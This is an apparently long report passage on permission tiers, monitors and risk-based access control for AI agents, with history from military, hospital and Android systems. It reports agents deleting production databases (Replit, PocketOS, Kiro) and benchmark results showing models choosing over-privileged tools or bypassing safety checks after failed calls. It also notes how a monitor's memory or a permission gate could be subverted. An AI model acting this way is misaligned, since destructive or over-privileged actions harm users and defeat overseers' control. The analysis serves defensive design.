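| Three risk levels | Tool hidden until a trusted step established authorization | Shell probably hidden at first, but able to send the deletion once authorized |
| Protocol hints | Probably a warning, depending on the client | Depends on how the client treats the shell |
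| R0 to R3 | R3, with more checking but no automatic refusal | R3 if the rules recognized a deletion in the arguments |
| GitLab's read, write and delete | A prompt for the user | A prompt, if the shell counted as a write tool |

Railway's repair lowers the privilege that Microsoft's rings require for the deletion. Before the change, the deletion was irreversible through the programming interface and required Ring 1. With a 48-hour undo, it counts as reversible and requires only Ring 2, so an agent with the tutorial's trust score of 0.72 could perform it. The lower tier is defensible because the data can now be recovered. But customers would still be unable to use the service until someone noticed the deletion and reversed it.

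Timing made the difference in an earlier case at Replit, whose AI agent builds software for people who may not program. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted customer Jason Lemkin's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the production system. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. A fixed tier for database changes would have been the same before and during the freeze, unless an administrator had remembered to raise it. Replit later separated its development and production databases, which changed the agent's protection domain instead of the action's tier.

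A disputed case at Amazon shows why access and context can be hard to separate. In February 2026, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let the company's Kiro agent make certain changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", reportedly interrupting a customer system for 13 hours. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. Both explanations could be true. Deleting and recreating an environment is a routine way to repair a test system, but the access controls apparently let the agent do it to a system customers were using. A tier that required approval for deletions might not have helped if the engineers' permission already covered the change.

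### How people respond to approval requests

Many schemes refer uncertain actions to the user, who may know the context that the tier leaves out. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though its earlier article on its automated checker said 93 percent.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate, just as careless ones can. In the example of 1,000 deletions, a perfect reviewer would approve the 980 harmless ones, or 98 percent. A reviewer who caught only 3 of the 20 dangerous ones would approve 99.7 percent. To tell good reviewers from bad ones, researchers need to know which requests are dangerous.

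Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. At that rate, about 17 of the 20 dangerous deletions in the example would go ahead.

Testers refused the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time early in a session and about 5 percent of the time after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence that frequent prompts make people less attentive, although the testers who saw more prompts may have differed in other ways. The early rate matters more, because most testers approved the command even before they had seen many prompts. Asking less often might restore some attention, but on these figures it would not make people reliable reviewers.

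The study has weaknesses. Anthropic published it to support replacing manual prompts with an automated check, and the testers had none of their own data at risk. A developer working on a live business might be more careful or more rushed.

People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent. The agent proposed 18 actions in a day, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action separately blocked most of these 7, approving 40.3 percent. Unwanted actions were much more common than in Anthropic's study, and the participants had practiced on examples first, which may explain part of the difference.

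Another group in the same experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it let through 60 percent of the unwanted actions, 20 percentage points more than the group that judged every action. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and someone approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The experiment shows that fewer prompts do not necessarily mean better decisions, but because Yan compared whole designs, it does not show why these people approved more.

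Evidence from code review supports habituation over longer periods. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared reviewers' early and later decisions on code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The approval rate for this code rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, while the reviewers left fewer or shorter comments. Their approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload fits this pattern better than reviewers learning that the agents' work was good. Code review gives people more time and information than a permission prompt does.

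Developers' accounts point to causes besides habit. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. Their quick approvals may be reasonable if they are ready to step in, but an agent can delete a database before anyone can interrupt it.

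Both studies recommend varying the prompts according to how dangerous the action is. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes fixed tiers, in which low-risk actions run automatically, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. It also suggests confirming the goal and scope before work begins. Users seem to engage more at that stage, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are probably about taste or design, not safety. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether the user could recover from the action, so that a reversible deletion can look less risky than a permanent one.

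*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an agent's action may lie outside the request. A better prompt would have to include that information. The PocketOS command identified its target only by a string of letters and digits, so even an attentive user shown the prompt could not have told from the command that the volume held the live database.

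## How permitted actions can add up to a forbidden result

A company may let an agent read the payroll file to prepare budget reports, and let it email people outside the company to answer customers. Together, these permissions would allow the agent to leak salaries, so the company adopts a rule that the agent must not send messages outside after reading private data.

A table of risk tiers cannot express a rule against sending email after reading the payroll file. In one session, the agent might email a customer and then read the file, which is harmless. In another, it might read the file and then send the email, which breaks the rule. Both sessions contain the same two actions, so the table allows both sessions if it allows both actions, and stops both if it forbids either one. Adding the arguments to each action's label does not help if the email looks the same each time.

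### One bit of memory

To enforce the rule, a monitor needs one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has read private data during the session. The monitor therefore has two states, clean and exposed. It starts in the clean state, where the agent may do anything, and moves to the exposed state when the agent reads private data. In the exposed state, the agent may do anything except send a message outside. No action returns the monitor to the clean state, so only a new session resets it.

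| Step | Request | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a customer | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| 2 | Read the payroll file | Clean | Allow | Exposed |
| 3 | Write a budget report | Exposed | Allow | Exposed |
| 4 | Email a customer | Exposed | Stop | Exposed |

Steps 1 and 4 are the same request but get different answers. A tier table always gives the same request the same answer because it amounts to a machine with only one state. A monitor of this kind is called memoryless, while one whose answers depend on earlier actions is called history-based.

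### What a monitor can enforce

The two-state machine comes from Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper published in 2000. (This is Fred Schneider of Cornell, not the safety engineer Daniel Schneider.) He asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. He proved that any such policy must meet three conditions:

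- Each run of the program is acceptable or unacceptable by itself, without comparison to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the policy, no later step can make it acceptable, because the monitor cannot know what the program will do next.
- Every violation happens after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call policies of this kind safety properties, a term unrelated to functional safety. They include ordinary access control and, as Basin et al. (2012) note, access control based on history.

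A rule that a seller must deliver whatever a customer has paid for is not a safety property. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Similarly, a monitor can stop an agent from deleting a database before backing it up, but it cannot make the agent finish moving the data to a new one. A monitor that can also hold back actions or insert its own can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

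Rules about information flow fail the first condition. Suppose an agent reads a salary and then emails a customer to propose meeting at three o'clock. If it would have proposed four o'clock had the salary been higher, the message reveals something about the salary. The record of one session is not enough to detect this, because it does not include what the agent would have done with a higher salary.

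Monitors therefore enforce stricter rules that they can check. The two-state machine stops every outside message after the agent has read the payroll file, including those unrelated to salaries. Schneider warned that a stricter policy may forbid acceptable behavior. At the extreme, a monitor could satisfy any safety property by preventing the program from running.

Even a safety property can be impossible to enforce. A monitor cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a file, because it cannot stop time from passing. A monitor also has to observe every relevant action, and the program it watches must not be able to change the monitor's memory. An agent that could edit the file where the monitor stores its bit could reset that bit.

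### The Brewer-Nash rule

Financial firms used a history-based rule long before AI agents existed. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) describes the rule, under which an analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. This requirement had the force of law in Britain.

Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall model keeps each company's files in a dataset and groups the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may open a file if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a conflict class in which they have opened nothing. A new analyst can therefore start with Bank A, Oil Company A or Oil Company B. After reading Oil Company A's files, the analyst may still read Bank A's but not Oil Company B's, because the two oil companies compete. A colleague who started with Oil Company B may not read Oil Company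 A's files.

The system records past access in a matrix with a row for each person and a column for each file. Lampson's access matrix has a similar layout but records what each person may do. Enforcing the rule takes little memory. With three conflict classes of three companies each, an analyst has read either nothing or one company's files in each class. That gives four possibilities per class and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states, which fit in six bits.

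Brewer and Nash tried to get the same result with the labels of the Bell-LaPadula model, a military scheme that compares a person's clearance with a file's classification. They could assign each analyst one of the 27 permitted combinations of companies in advance. This kept competitors' files apart, but the analysts could no longer choose their clients. And when an analyst fell ill, managers could not safely give that analyst's client to a colleague, because the labels did not show whether the colleague had already read a competitor's files.

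Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, replied that labels could enforce the policy. In his scheme, a person's label rises as they read more, so the label records their reading history. The objection therefore applies to labels that never change, such as fixed risk tiers.

Two analysts can still break the rule together. An analyst who works for Oil Company A and Bank A can copy the oil company's secrets into the bank's dataset, where an analyst who works for Oil Company B and Bank A can read them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash let people write to a company's dataset only if they cannot read any other company's confidential files. An analyst with two clients therefore cannot write to either dataset, which is a severe restriction.

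### When one tool can do the work of many

A shell makes sequence rules hard to enforce, because one tool can both read files and send messages. The two-state monitor may be unable to tell which a command will do. If it treats every shell command as possibly both, the first command puts the monitor in the exposed state, and it blocks the second. If it treats shell commands as neither, the agent can read and send anything through the shell.

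Tiers have a similar problem. In Lin and colleagues' five-tier scheme, for example, a shell in the execute tier could also send and delete data, which belong to higher tiers. The tiers then have equivalent privilege, like the VAX modes that ring compression merged, and the agent's real limit is:

effective limit = highest tier of any effect that a permitted tool can produce

An agent with such a shell can effectively act at the destructive tier, the highest, so blocking the separate tools for sending and deleting achieves little. To restore the difference between tiers, the developer has to restrict what the shell can reach, for example by cutting off its network access.

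Another solution is to give the agent narrower tools. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, recommends putting sensitive services behind tools with a fixed format. A separate program holds the credentials and contacts the service, so the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, and cannot use any part of the service that no tool covers.

The software that runs an agent may lack internal boundaries too. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Every component of OpenClaw runs with all the rights of the user who starts it. These components include the code that builds prompts, the code that loads add-on skills and the permission gate that decides whether a tool may run. A fault in any of them can therefore expose everything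 the user can reach. The gate also lacks the isolation that Schneider required, since it has no more privilege than the code around it.

Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories about OpenClaw, dating from late January to mid-May 2026, for which they could recover the faulty code. Of these, 146 were rated high or critical in severity, and the most common weakness was a way of bypassing an authorization check. The researchers used the 229 earlier advisories to write rules for two standard code scanners, then tested the rules on the 217 later advisories. The new rules raised the share of flaws found from 22 to 67 percent with one scanner and from 14 to 75 percent with the other.

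Those figures are generous, because a scanner got credit for any warning in a file that the eventual repair changed. When the researchers ran the rules on OpenClaw's current code and checked 50 of the warnings, only 6 matched the weakness the rule described. The audit covers one product and only disclosed flaws, so it cannot show how often agents exceed their limits in practice. But it gives good reason not to rely on a permission gate that runs inside the program it is supposed to control.

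### How often agents choose more power than they need

If a tier table permits an agent to use both a narrow tool and a broad one, the agent chooses between them. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that measures which tools agents choose. Each of its 544 simulated tasks comes with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which can complete the task. To look up an appointment, for example, an agent might use a tool that reads the calendar or one that can also search the user's email and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient.

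The agent has up to five turns. The benchmark makes calls to low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to privilege, such as connection errors. The agent can retry, switch to another low-privilege tool or use a high-privilege one. The benchmark counts the agent as over-privileged if it uses a high-privilege tool before trying all three low-privilege tools.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of tasks. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, had the worst rates, at 64.9 and 55.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 percent. Most models were more likely to use administrator rights or bypass a safety check than to extend an action to more people or systems than the task required.

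Failed calls had a large effect on which tools GPT-5.2 chose. It chose a high-privilege tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one low-privilege tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The scoring is strict, since a person whose first two tools had failed might also try a stronger one. Still, this behavior can be dangerous outside a simulation, as when the PocketOS agent ran into an obstacle and used an overly powerful token.

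Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. In one model, this training cut the score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4 to 10.5 percent, but over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8 to 62.5 percent. In another model, over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Instructing models to prefer low-privilege tools reduced these choices, but less so after failed calls. Training models directly on tool choice worked better and lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27 percent.

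All the tools were simulated, and developers have since released stronger models, so the rates may not apply to current agents. The benchmark still shows why a limit on the most powerful permitted tool is not enough, since every agent in the test had permission to use all six tools.

### Limits on a whole session

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts what an agent may combine in one session. It is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, which developers cannot yet reliably detect. An agent may have no more than two of these properties:

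- It processes input from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as human approval, or start a new session with an empty context. An email assistant could comply by reading only messages from trusted senders, or by working in a test environment without private data. It could also read everything but send replies only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

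If the developer chooses two properties in advance and withholds the third, a monitor can enforce the rule without remembering what the agent has done. But Meta also allows some changes during a session. An agent may browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems, provided that it can no longer communicate outside. A monitor could enforce this with two bits, one for untrusted content and one for private data, and block outside communication when both are set. This is less restrictive than the payroll rule, because an agent that had read salaries but no untrusted content could still email the company's accountant.

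Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and reports no tests. It acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes or excessive privileges. In one of its examples, the rule permits a coding agent to change production systems with little human intervention as long as the agent reads only trusted material. The PocketOS agent would probably have complied with the rule too, since nobody has reported that hostile input caused the deletion.

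The rule may also exclude the agents people most want. McKerchar observes that useful agents tend to need all three properties. He adds that planted instructions can carry over into a new session if the agent has saved them in long-term memory, so starting with an empty context does not always remove them.

### When several agents share the work

A monitor that watches one agent can miss a leak that passes through several. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an accounting agent that reads payroll data, a finance agent that puts some of it in a budget report, and a sales agent that sends the report to a customer. If each agent had its own two-state monitor, the sales agent's would still be in the clean state, because that agent never opened the payroll file. The oil company's secrets passed through the bank's dataset in the same way.

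Chen and colleagues therefore store the session's history outside the agents. Their system, OpenAgentFlow, intercepts each action just before it takes effect. When an agent reads a protected source, the system records sensitive values such as phone numbers. It then looks for those values in later actions by any agent. This is more precise than a single bit, because an email that contains none of the recorded values can go out.

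They tested it on 300 constructed cases, 172 of which their policy should block. The table compares it with three existing safeguards. One, the text classifier Llama Guard, appears twice because they tested it with and without earlier text.

| Method | Information available | Forbidden actions blocked | Allowed actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAgentFlow | Current action and recorded values | 95.3% | 7.8% |
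| AgentSpec, a rule checker | Current action and log of earlier ones | 94.2% | 8.6% |
| Llama Guard | Text of current action | 77.9% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | Text of current and earlier actions | 53.5% | 0% |
| VeriSafe, an action checker | Current action | 37.8% | 21.1% |

AgentSpec made only three more errors than OpenAgentFlow, so access to the history probably mattered more than the rest of the design. But Llama Guard did worse when given the earlier text, which suggests that a history helps only a program that can use it well. Llama Guard also blocked most of the forbidden actions without any history, so many of them must have been recognizable from their text alone.

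On AgentDojo-Traj, a public set of 1,220 recorded agent actions, OpenAgentFlow stopped 340 of the 352 unsafe actions and interfered with 17 of the 868 safe ones (about 2 percent). It referred 502 of the actions, including 346 of the unsafe ones, to a language model for a final judgement. When the same model judged every action alone, it caught slightly more of the unsafe ones but interfered with 11.4 percent of the safe ones. The result supports combining rules with a model, but it is weaker evidence for the value of stored history. In trials on an Android emulator, OpenAgentFlow blocked 82.5 percent of attacks.

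OpenAgentFlow can only check actions that pass through its checkpoints. Its matching can also miss values that an agent has disguised or partly rewritten. For example, a report can say that managers earn twice as much as clerks without containing any figure from the payroll file. Data-flow tracking, as in the CaMeL design, does not depend on recognizing the text.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, looks for dangerous combinations before the agents run. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, and if their permissions reach far enough across the company. The distance between two resources is:

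distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and sensitivity is a factor from 1 to 2. Suppose Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, one level below the top. With a sensitivity of 1.75, a finance report and an engineering policy are 1.75 × 2⁻³ ≈ 0.219 apart. Two equally sensitive resources in the same finance unit, at depth 3, are only about 0.014 apart. The company chooses the distance at which a connection counts, and Parisel's example uses 0.219.

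The method then follows the arrows and flags three patterns:

- An agent can approve another's access and also influence what that agent does.
- An agent can influence the one that approves its access.
- A chain of influence connects parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

In the example, one agent asks for access to a software release and writes evidence to a queue. A second agent reads the queue and decides whether to grant the request. Each permission looks ordinary, but together they let the first agent influence a decision about its own access, so the method flags the pair.

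The analysis deliberately assumes the worst case, in which an agent can exploit every permission of every agent it can influence, even through a long chain. It may therefore produce many false alarms where agents share a workspace. It can also miss connections between closely related resources. In the example, the second agent can write its decision to a queue that the first agent reads, but the method draws no arrow in that direction because the distance is only 0.014. Parisel demonstrates the method on one invented company and proposes it as a way to find where permissions need redesign, approval gates or checks at run time.

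## Access control that computes risk when a request arrives

Long before AI agents existed, armies, hospitals and companies found that fixed permissions did not suit much of their work. A document's secrecy label did not change when a battle began, and a nurse's job title did not show which patients needed her that afternoon. In the early 2000s, researchers began to design systems that judge each request by its circumstances. Some also tried to calculate how much damage granting each permission was likely to cause.

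### Rules that compare attributes

An access rule can use several facts at once instead of a single label. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) set out this approach for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*. An attribute is a recorded fact, such as a person's job, a file's owner or the time of day. The system checks a policy against the attributes of the subject, the object, the requested action and sometimes the environment.

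Suppose a hospital lets nurses read the records of patients on their own ward during their shift:

permit if role = nurse, and nurse's ward = patient's ward, and action = read, and time is within the shift

When a nurse on ward 3 asks for a patient's record, the program guarding the records passes the request to a separate decision point. The decision point looks up the nurse's role, ward and shift and the patient's ward, applies the rule, and sends back "permit" or "deny". If the patient moves to ward 5 an hour later, the same request gets the opposite answer, even though the rule and the nurse's role are the same.

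The decision can be wrong if the records are out of date. For example, if no one has recorded that the patient has moved, the nurse can still read the file. The rule also covers only circumstances that its author foresaw, so it would refuse access to a nurse who ran to ward 5 to help in an emergency.

*Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (Windley, 2025) describes ways to fit temporary needs into such rules. A company can allow access to payroll functions only while staff are processing payroll, or give an engineer extra access while she is on call. It can also add emergency "break-glass" access, which lets someone into a production system when something has failed unexpectedly.

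NIST (2014) reported that software companies had been selling attribute-based access control features for about a decade without agreement on what they should include, and that buyers could not accurately assess the benefits and difficulties.

### Checks that continue during use

Most access control systems check permission only before access begins. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), Park and Sandhu proposed checking during use as well. Their model, usage control, also adds obligations and conditions to the usual permissions. An obligation is an action someone must take to gain access, and a condition is a requirement about the environment rather than the user or the object.

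An online archive might charge 10 cents a minute to view a rare map. The reader must accept a licence (an obligation), the archive's server must not be overloaded (a condition), and the reader must have money in her account. If she starts with one dollar, the archive closes the map after ten minutes, even though her request was valid when she made it.

Her balance is an attribute that changes because she uses the map. Park, Zhang and Sandhu (2004), in *Attribute Mutability in Usage Control*, contrast this with traditional attributes, which only an administrator can change. The payroll monitor's clean or exposed state is the same kind of attribute as her balance.

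Changeable attributes make a system harder to get right. If the reader has one dollar left in her account and opens two maps at once, both sessions may let her spend that same dollar. *Specifying a Usage Control System* lists simultaneous use among the main difficulties, along with obligations and continuous checking.

### A budget for leaks

Neither approach accounts for how much risk an organization is willing to take. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US Department of Defense, addressed this in a December 2004 report. According to Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004), the panel found that the rules for secret documents were so rigid that people avoided them. Troops in Iraq treated images from Predator drones as unclassified and improvised ways to protect them. Other staff gave documents too low a classification to make them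 easier to carry to meetings.

The panel thought the government was wrong to aim for the least possible risk. All operations involve some risk, so avoiding it completely would mean stopping them. The panel proposed that the government decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing in a year, then share information more widely until the risk reached that limit.

This meant rating each transaction instead of each document. In the panel's example, reported by The Washington Times (2004), letting a cleared person view a document once on a secure terminal is less risky than giving the same person a paper copy, even though the document's label is the same in both cases. The panel suggested measuring risk in tokens, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day.

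J. William Leonard, who oversaw the government's secrecy rules, broadly agreed with the criticism but sharply distinguished the battlefield from the offices of Washington. He added that since September 2001 agencies had been freer to share secrets in an emergency. The panel objected that nobody could calibrate this freedom. Secrecy News criticized the report for not considering how classification serves agencies' political interests or what would stand in the way of replacing it.

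*Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, a proposal for military systems from the same decade, weighs the risk of granting access against the person's need for the information. The system estimates the risk from the person's trustworthiness, the security of their equipment and the danger of their location. If the risk is acceptable, the policy may still require the person to show a need. If the risk is too high, the policy determines whether a strong enough need can override it, whereas under the older "need to know" rule, need could only restrict access. Troops under fire might therefore receive a document over insecure equipment, while an office worker with the same equipment would not.

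### How Fuzzy MLS calculates a risk

Researchers at IBM and the Department of Defense turned the general idea into a formula. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, started from multi-level security (MLS) under the Bell-LaPadula model, which requires a reader's clearance to be at least as high as the file's sensitivity. They replaced this yes-or-no comparison with an expected loss:

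risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorized disclosure

In their example there are ten levels, and the value rises tenfold with each, so a file at level 4 is worth 10⁴ = 10,000 units. The probability has two parts. P1 is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and leaks the file, and it depends on an index:

temptation index = 10^(file level − clearance level) ÷ (11 − file level)

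P1 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − index))

The index increases as the file becomes more sensitive and decreases as the reader becomes more trusted, but it never reaches zero, because the researchers believed that anyone can be tempted. The index grows without limit as the file's level approaches 11, which is just above the highest file level. The researchers thought that a machine should not decide about anything that sensitive. P1 reaches one half when the index is 3.

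P2 is the chance of a slip of the tongue, reduced according to how willing the organization is to accept that chance. The organization is more willing when the reader has a strong need for that kind of information. P1 and P2 combine as P = P1 + P2 − P1 × P2.

Suppose an analyst with clearance 3 asks to read a report at level 4, which ordinary MLS would refuse.

1. The report is worth 10,000 units.
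2. The temptation index is 10^(4 − 3) ÷ (11 − 4) = 1.43.
3. P1 is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.57) = 0.172.
4. If the chance of a slip is 0.10 and the analyst's need makes the organization 80 percent willing to accept it, P2 is 0.10 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.02.
5. The combined probability is 0.1720 + 0.02 − 0.0034 = 0.1886.
6. The risk is 0.1886 × 10,000 = 1,886 units.

The organization sets two limits on the risk scale. Below the soft limit the system allows access freely, and above the hard limit it refuses. Between them it allows access with precautions, such as recording everything for later review, making the analyst use a secure room or limiting how fast she can take data out. With a soft limit of 1,000 and a hard limit of 5,000, the results for the same report would be:

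| Analyst's clearance | Probability of disclosure | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Almost 1 | About 10,000 | Refuse |
| 3 | 0.189 | 1,886 | Allow with precautions |
| 4 | 0.073 | 732 | Allow |

The system can also deduct the risk above the soft limit, here 886 units, from the analyst's budget. If she starts with 2,000 units, she can make two such requests and will have 228 left, too few for a third. Her remaining budget therefore partly reflects what she has already read. Cheng and colleagues hoped this would help with files that are more sensitive together than separately, which ordinary MLS had never handled well.

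The choice of limits matters as much as the formula. With the limits above, an analyst with clearance 5 could not read a file at level 5, though ordinary MLS would allow it, because the file is worth 100,000 units and the risk comes to 7,444. A file at level 3 is worth only 1,000 units, so its risk can never exceed the soft limit, and someone with the lowest clearance could read it freely. An organization that adopted the formula would have to check the effect of its limits at every level, and could adjust them as conditions changed. Cheng and colleagues imagined a brokerage that shares its secrets more widely during a market crisis, when ignorance could do more harm than a leak.

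They built the model into System S, an IBM prototype for analyzing large data streams, but used it only for people reading the results. The analysis programs kept fixed labels, and an ordinary program could never read data above its own label. P1 describes a person's temptation, and the formula has no equivalent for a faulty or hostile program.

A system that can make exceptions to secrecy rules is also an attractive target. Cheng and colleagues wrote that a real deployment would need to run on an extremely secure hypervisor, such as the VAX virtual-machine monitor. Paul Karger had worked on both projects. Early versions of System S used existing hypervisors that did not meet this standard.

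### Dividing up the budget

An organization that limits its total risk must still decide who may take that risk. Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007), in *Trading in Risk*, considered letting managers divide it in advance, letting employees apply for shares, or passing it down through departments, but they preferred a market. An employee who expected to gain a lot from a document could buy risk tokens from a colleague who had no good use for them, so employees would take risks where the benefit was greatest.

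In simulations by Molloy and colleagues, the market produced more benefit for the risk taken than the other methods or ordinary MLS. But the researchers assumed that employees act rationally and that someone can estimate benefits and damage reasonably well, which is the hardest part in practice. A market also creates new dangers, since a foreign government could give a spy money to buy tokens, and an employee could hoard tokens and leave colleagues unable to work. The researchers thought that the right incentives and a record of every trade would limit such abuse.

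Salim, Reid and colleagues (2013), in *Budget-aware Role Based Access Control*, objected that Fuzzy MLS gives the most tokens to the people with the highest clearance, who can then do the most harm if they turn dishonest. The 2007 report left the division of tokens open, but any organization would be tempted to divide them that way. In Salim and colleagues' design, even routine access uses up some of a person's budget. Each record takes a few units if the person's role already includes the permission and more if it doesn't. If a record takes 1 unit, a clerk with a budget of 100 can copy at most 100 records, even if her role gives her access to a million.

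### Android's move to questions at run time

Mobile phones brought access decisions made at the time of a request to far more people than any military system did. Until 2015, Android showed users a list of permissions when they installed an app and made them accept the whole list or do without the app. In 2012 Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied 308 Android users online and 25 in a laboratory. Only 17 percent of each group paid attention to the list when installing an app, and 3 percent of the online group could answer three questions about what the permissions meant.

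Android 6.0, released in 2015, made apps ask for sensitive permissions, such as location or contacts, while they were running. Users could refuse one permission and keep the app. But Android usually asked only the first time and then reused the answer, so after the first request a permission was nearly as fixed as in earlier versions. Someone who gave an app her location to find a nearby restaurant had also given it her location at home that night.

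In a 2015 field study, Primal Wijesekera and colleagues gave 36 people phones with a modified version of Android that recorded 27 million data points about apps' use of protected resources. The researchers then showed participants some of the requests and what had been on the screen at the time. At least 80 percent of participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Their answers depended partly on whether they expected the app to need the data at that moment. The sample was small, and people may say they would block a request but allow it when they are in a hurry.

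In a second study, published in 2017, the same group collected decisions from 131 people and trained a program to predict them from the circumstances and each person's earlier choices. The program was right 96.8 percent of the time and made about a quarter as many errors as Android's method of asking once. This is good evidence that users' preferences depend on context and that software can learn them. The result doesn't show whether those preferences were safe, because the researchers counted a prediction as correct if it matched the user's decision.

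Bram Bonné and colleagues observed 157 people using the new Android prompts for six weeks and asked for their reasons immediately after each decision. Participants granted 84 percent of requests. Those who refused often said the app should not need the permission, so they were judging the request against the app's purpose. Users approve coding agents' prompts at a higher rate, perhaps because a dangerous shell command is harder to recognize than an unnecessary request for contacts.

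Google later built some of this context into Android's permissions. Since 2019, users have been able to let an app access their location only while they are using it, and since 2020 they have been able to grant some permissions for a single occasion. Android also withdraws permissions from apps that a user has not opened for months.

### What organizations adopted

The RAdAC proposal projected a full version for "2016 and beyond". That version would need reliable information about every user and computer, policies that machines could read, and risk calculations fast enough to seem instantaneous. *A Report on the Privilege (Access) Management Workshop* (Sokol, 2010) lists RAdAC among the subjects of the workshop, which NIST and the National Security Agency held in September 2009.

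Companies have since adopted the risk bands much more than the budgets, and markets in risk have largely remained in research papers. Microsoft's sign-in service, for example, can rate a login as low, medium or high risk from signs such as an unfamiliar location. An administrator can let low-risk logins through, require a second proof of identity for medium-risk ones and block high-risk ones. The middle band serves the same purpose as in Fuzzy MLS, but the user spends no tokens.

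Hospitals have used a simpler method, letting staff override a refusal and reviewing the override later. Salim and colleagues describe a study of eight Norwegian hospitals by Lillian Røstad and others. Staff made 17 percent of all record accesses through the override, and 74 percent of staff had permission to use it. In one month, staff opened 54 percent of active records this way at least once, and there were too many overrides for anyone to monitor.

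This result weakens the case for relying on later review. Schneier's *Laissez-Faire Access Control* described Dartmouth research that favored letting people take the access they needed and auditing the results. The Norwegian hospitals did roughly that, but auditing is useful only if reviewers can keep up. Salim and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on the accesses with the highest prices. Even a risk score too inaccurate to decide requests by itself can help with this, because it only has to rank the worst cases near the top.

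### Guesses, refusals and blame

Cheng and colleagues called their probabilities guesses. They required only that a higher temptation index mean a higher probability, and argued that every access rule, including a fixed label, is a guess about what people will do. Molloy and colleagues added that a cap on tokens limits the total even when the estimates are wrong. But the cap doesn't limit the damage. If the system underestimates every risk tenfold, an analyst who spends 2,000 units has exposed the organization to an expected loss of 20,000 units.

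Even a good estimate can go out of date. The plan for an attack is extremely sensitive the day before and much less so the day after. Clark, Tapiador and colleagues (2010), in *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity*, extended Fuzzy MLS to handle labels that change over time or may be wrong. More elaborate estimates can also take longer to compute. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* questions whether such calculations can keep up with many requests, and warns that a malicious user may do damage before any precaution takes effect.

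Refusals become harder to explain too. Under ordinary MLS, the analyst learns that she has clearance 3 and needs clearance 4. Under Fuzzy MLS, the same request may succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday because she has spent her budget or a security officer has lowered a limit. Molloy and colleagues accept that whether a given person may do a given thing is no longer fixed, which also makes it harder to check a policy in advance. Their design shows the user a price before she commits, so she can ask for something cheaper, such as viewing a document on screen instead of printing it. She can see from the price what would make the request acceptable, but not why the system rates it so risky.

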